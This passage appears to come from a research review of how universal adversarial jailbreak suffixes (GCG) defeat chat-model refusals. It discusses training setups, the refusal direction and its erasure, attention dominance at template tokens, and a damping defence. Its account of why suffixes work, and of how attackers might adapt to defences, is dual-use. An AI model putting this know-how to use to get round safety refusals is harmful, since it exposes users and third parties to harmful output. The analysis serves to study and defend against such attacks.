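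Multi-prompt training can be unstable, as a second baseline in the paper shows. This baseline lengthens the suffix one token at a time, using the same 25 requests. On Qwen, the finished suffix worked on one of 100 new requests. When the researchers changed only the target opening, the resulting suffix worked on 57. They suspect the first run was an unlucky failure, but a single run of each kind can't separate luck from the effect of the target. An evaluator who compared only one of these suffixes with single-request ones could have concluded that multi-prompt training helps or that it doesn't, depending on which suffix they used.

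The computing times are more useful. Across the three models, the separate suffixes took about 64 hours on an A100 processor and the shared ones about 16. The ratio is about four to one, the same as 100 requests to 25, which fits the rule of thumb given earlier.

### A fairer test, and the models it should include

A direct test would give every method the same computation and the same requests. With 24 training requests, for example, an evaluator could compare:

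- 24 suffixes, each trained on one request
- six suffixes, each trained on four requests
- one suffix trained on all 24

The evaluator would choose the best suffix from each group on the same validation requests and score it once on the same test requests. The last group has only one suffix, so the evaluator should choose among checkpoints from its run. Otherwise, only the other groups would benefit from selection. The evaluator should also report each group's average, to show how much of the result comes from training and how much from selection.

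The middle group matters because training and selection can be combined. The BOSS search described earlier does this by training several suffixes on the same 20 requests and choosing among them. The best mixture may well lie between the extremes, and the results for Gemma and Qwen suggest that it may differ between models.

The whole comparison needs repeating with at least five or ten seeds. Ben-Tov and colleagues used three, which was enough to show a clear difference on Gemma, but two wins out of three on Llama are almost uninformative.

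The largest gap in the evidence is that these papers don't test whether training on many requests helps on open models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They compared single-request suffixes with shared ones, or with each other, only on chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues also trained shared suffixes on models with 13 billion parameters, but they trained no single-request suffixes on those models for comparison. TypeSafe doesn't publish Jev's weights, so Jev provides no evidence about the effect of model size. Huang and colleagues used larger models only as targets for transfer, which can't show how a suffix trained on those models would behave.

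## Why a suffix found on some requests works on others

Some suffixes that GCG optimises on a single request also work on many others, even though the loss includes no other requests. One explanation is that a model refuses very different requests through the same internal mechanism. If refusals to help with burglary and fraud both depend on a few shared features inside the network, a suffix that disturbs those features for one request may also disturb them for the other.

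### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation, and updates that list in every layer. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the difference between two activations is a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones:

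$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $H$ and $B$ are the harmful and harmless instructions, and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activation at one layer and one token position after instruction $t$. Each layer and position gives a candidate for $\mathbf{r}$, and the final $\mathbf{r}$ is the candidate that best controlled refusals on separate validation instructions.

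They then changed activations while the model was running. To erase the direction, they removed the part of every activation that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one. They did this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since behaviour changed when only the activations did, the direction is part of what causes refusals.

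Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by editing the models' weights, and compared its ASR on HarmBench requests with GCG's:

| Model | Direction erased | One GCG suffix for many requests | Per-prompt GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

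On all five models, the shared suffix's ASR was within nine points of the ASR from erasing the direction. This fits the idea that a universal suffix works mainly by suppressing that direction, though robust models may simply resist both attacks. Per-prompt suffixes did much better than erasure on the Llama-2 models, so they probably exploit something else as well. The system prompt also matters, since erasing the direction without it gave an ASR of 61% to 80% on the Llama-2 models.

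### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen-1.8B 128 harmful instructions that it refuses, each without a suffix, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the instructions with no suffix or a random one. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions.

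The suffix did this through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and adds in information from them in proportion to those weights. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally give most of their weight to the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was added, that weight moved to the suffix and the heads contributed less to the refusal direction.

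This evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one suffix, which the team had already identified as universal for that model. It can't show whether suffixes that work on only a few requests suppress the direction less.

### Ten thousand suffixes per model

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* makes that comparison on a large scale. For each of four models, the researchers ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, then tried the 10,000 suffixes on the other requests. They measured how far suffix $j$ pushed request $i$ away from refusal:

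$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{r}\rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}_{ij}, \mathbf{r}\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the activation for the request alone, $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ is the activation with the suffix added, and the angle brackets give the amount of each activation that lies along $\mathbf{r}$. A regression then predicted success from this push, from how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction, and from how far the suffix moved the activation in other directions. The first three rows of the table give the change in the log-odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation.

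| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal activation of the request alone | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Movement in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation these measures explain | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variation explained after adding other differences between requests and between suffixes | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% |

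Of the three measures, the push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. A push one standard deviation stronger multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and 3 on Llama-3.2. The three measures leave most of the variation in attack success on Llama-3.2 unexplained.

How similar two requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on any model. This is evidence against the simpler idea that a suffix works on new requests because they resemble the one it was trained on. But all the requests were harmful questions from one benchmark, so similarity might matter more across a wider range of requests.

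The regression only weakly explains universality. It predicts whether a suffix works on a request from how far the suffix pushes activations away from refusal on that same request, and a model that is about to comply will probably have a low refusal activation whatever the reason. The result shows that successful suffixes usually move activations away from refusal, but not why some suffixes do so on many requests and others on few.

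The researchers also added a term to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2 that rewarded a larger push. The average ASR rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% at two others. The push therefore seems to have some causal effect, but optimising for it directly helped only a little.

### Blocking the path from the suffix to the reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how a suffix influences the reply. A few chat-template tokens sit between the suffix and the reply, marking the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, a suffix can't change the activations of the request before it. It can affect only the tokens that follow, starting with the template tokens.

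In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma-2-2B and blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention from the template tokens. Blocking it from other groups, such as the tokens at the start of the reply, stopped attacks only occasionally.

Blocking the route through the template tokens still defeated nearly all the attacks when Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with "Sure". This counts against the possibility that blocking works only because the model needs those tokens to produce that opening. Even when they supplied the full affirmative opening, the block defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. The suffix therefore does more than produce the opening it was optimized for.

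They also tried the reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Also copying the outputs for the first few reply tokens raised the success rate slightly. For most attacks, then, what happens at the template tokens is both necessary and sufficient for success.

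### The dominance score

These experiments explain how individual attacks succeed. To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score, which measures how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from a given group of tokens $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\hat{D}_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{y}_{\mathcal{T}},\, \mathbf{y}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the total attention output in one layer, summed over its heads, and $\mathbf{y}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the part contributed by the tokens in $\mathcal{T}$. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the total output is (10, 0) and the suffix contributes (8, 1). The suffix's score is 0.8, because the score counts only the part of its contribution that points in the same direction as the total.

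GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the harmful request contributed very little in the upper half of the layers. The suffix's score varied widely among failed attacks.

For each of 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the suffix's dominance over a set of harmful instructions and compared that average with the suffix's universality score. The two were most strongly correlated in the later middle layers. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). A similar test with 100 suffixes on Qwen-2.5-1.5B gave a correlation of 0.62 in layer 21.

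Suffixes that work on more requests also tend to have higher dominance, meaning more influence on the template tokens. This correlation remained even among attacks that the model had refused, so it doesn't arise just because successful attacks have high dominance and universal suffixes succeed more often.

### What a correlation of 0.55 leaves unexplained

Squaring the correlation gives about 0.30, so dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. If the two are related the way jointly normal variables are, the suffix with the higher dominance in a random pair is also the more universal one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, so high dominance may be closer to a requirement for universality than a guarantee of it.

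The remaining variation could come from what the suffix adds to the template tokens, since the score measures only how much the suffix influences them. Two suffixes could have the same score even if one suppresses refusal and the other makes the model talk about something else. The score also leaves out the parts of each layer that process each token's activation separately.

Part of the correlation may reflect how far the search had progressed. The Gemma suffixes came from 300 GCG runs, and Ben-Tov and colleagues added suffixes from intermediate steps. Dominance rises during a run, and universality probably does too, so early suffixes may score low on both. Suffixes from the same run also resemble one another, which makes the interval of 0.47 to 0.62 too narrow. Measuring the correlation among final suffixes alone would avoid both problems.

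### Damping the strongest contributions

A stronger test is to reduce the suffix's influence and see whether attacks fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked all attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require knowing which tokens belong to a suffix, so it can run on ordinary messages too.

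They tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% had borderline results. They also measured performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Change on MMLU | Change on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |
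| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |

The 60% comes from the choice of prompts, so it doesn't measure how often GCG succeeds on these models. The drops are large and ordinary performance hardly changed, so these attacks depend on a small number of strong attention contributions. But most of the prompts were known successes, so almost any disturbance would have made some of them fail. Damping a random 1% of the contributions would show how much of the drop comes from choosing the strongest.

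The suffixes were also optimised against the undamped models. An attacker who ran GCG against a damped model might find suffixes that spread their influence over more tokens, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about the strength of the defence.

Interventions in the opposite direction support the same conclusion. Ben-Tov and colleagues obtained more universal suffixes from single requests by rewarding attention to the suffix. Huang and colleagues, who trained the 50 single-request suffixes, raised success on unseen requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo from 20% to 86% by using a new target reply and a loss that penalises the refusal direction.

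### Prefixes and other features

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) complicates the attention part of this account. It used GCG to optimise adversarial tokens placed before the request instead of after it. On Llama-2-7B, these prefixes succeeded on 35% of 100 AdvBench requests, compared with 40% for suffixes. On Qwen-2.5-7B, prefixes succeeded on 60% and suffixes on 45%. In successful prefix attacks, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial tokens.

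An attack can therefore succeed without drawing most of the attention away from the request. This doesn't contradict the results on suffixes, because a prefix comes before the request and can change how the model processes it. The template tokens may then pick up that change by attending to the request. Eddoubi and colleagues also measured attention from the reply's opening instead of from the template tokens, and they tested each string only on its own request. Their results limit what we can infer from attention about jailbreaks in general, but leave open whether dominance explains why suffixes are universal.

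*From Stories to Features* (2026) uses a different method, and its results also support a shared mechanism. It compares the activity of vectors for named concepts at the last template token before and after adding a GCG suffix. Across models, suffixes shifted activations towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure before the reply began. A shared mechanism would produce consistent shifts like these across requests, but the comparison doesn't show that the shifts cause the attacks to succeed or that larger shifts make a suffix more universal.

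A suffix may suppress refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful, rather than making the request look harmless. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. They are unsure, though, whether their own direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger.

### Luck in the search and the choice of request

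The rival explanation is that universal suffixes are lucky results of a search that varies from run to run. Huang and colleagues found that different random seeds give suffixes of very different strength for the same training request, and that some requests produce better suffixes on average. A study that reports only the best of many runs will therefore make universality look more common than it is.

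Huang and colleagues also counted how often each of 50 suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded over 50 requests and five models. The successes were very unevenly spread, and an even distribution would produce counts this uneven with a probability of only about 3 in 100,000. But the count included only one suffix per training request, so unlike their comparison over ten seeds, it can't distinguish the effect of the training request from luck in a single run.

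Luck explains which runs produce strong suffixes, but not why one suffix works on so many requests. The universality scores that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured vary far more than they would by chance if all the suffixes were equally good. A suffix that works on one request must therefore be more likely to work on others, so the requests share some weakness.

Suffixes also work more easily on some requests than on others. Huang and colleagues found that per-prompt and universal suffixes mostly worked on the same requests, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern. A suffix can get a moderate universality score by working on the easy requests and few others, so part of its apparent strength may come from how easy the requests in the test set are.

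The two explanations are compatible. A shared mechanism could make universal suffixes possible, while the seed and the training request determine whether a particular run finds one. Huang and colleagues hold a version of this view, suggesting that their best suffixes deactivate general safety mechanisms.

It is still unclear how much of the difference between suffixes the known mechanisms explain. Data from the experiment with 100 seeds per request could separate the effect of the training request from that of the seed, but the published figures combine both with differences between the target requests. A useful next test would compare suffixes trained on the same request for the same number of steps, to see whether those with higher dominance or a stronger push away from refusal work on more of the other requests.
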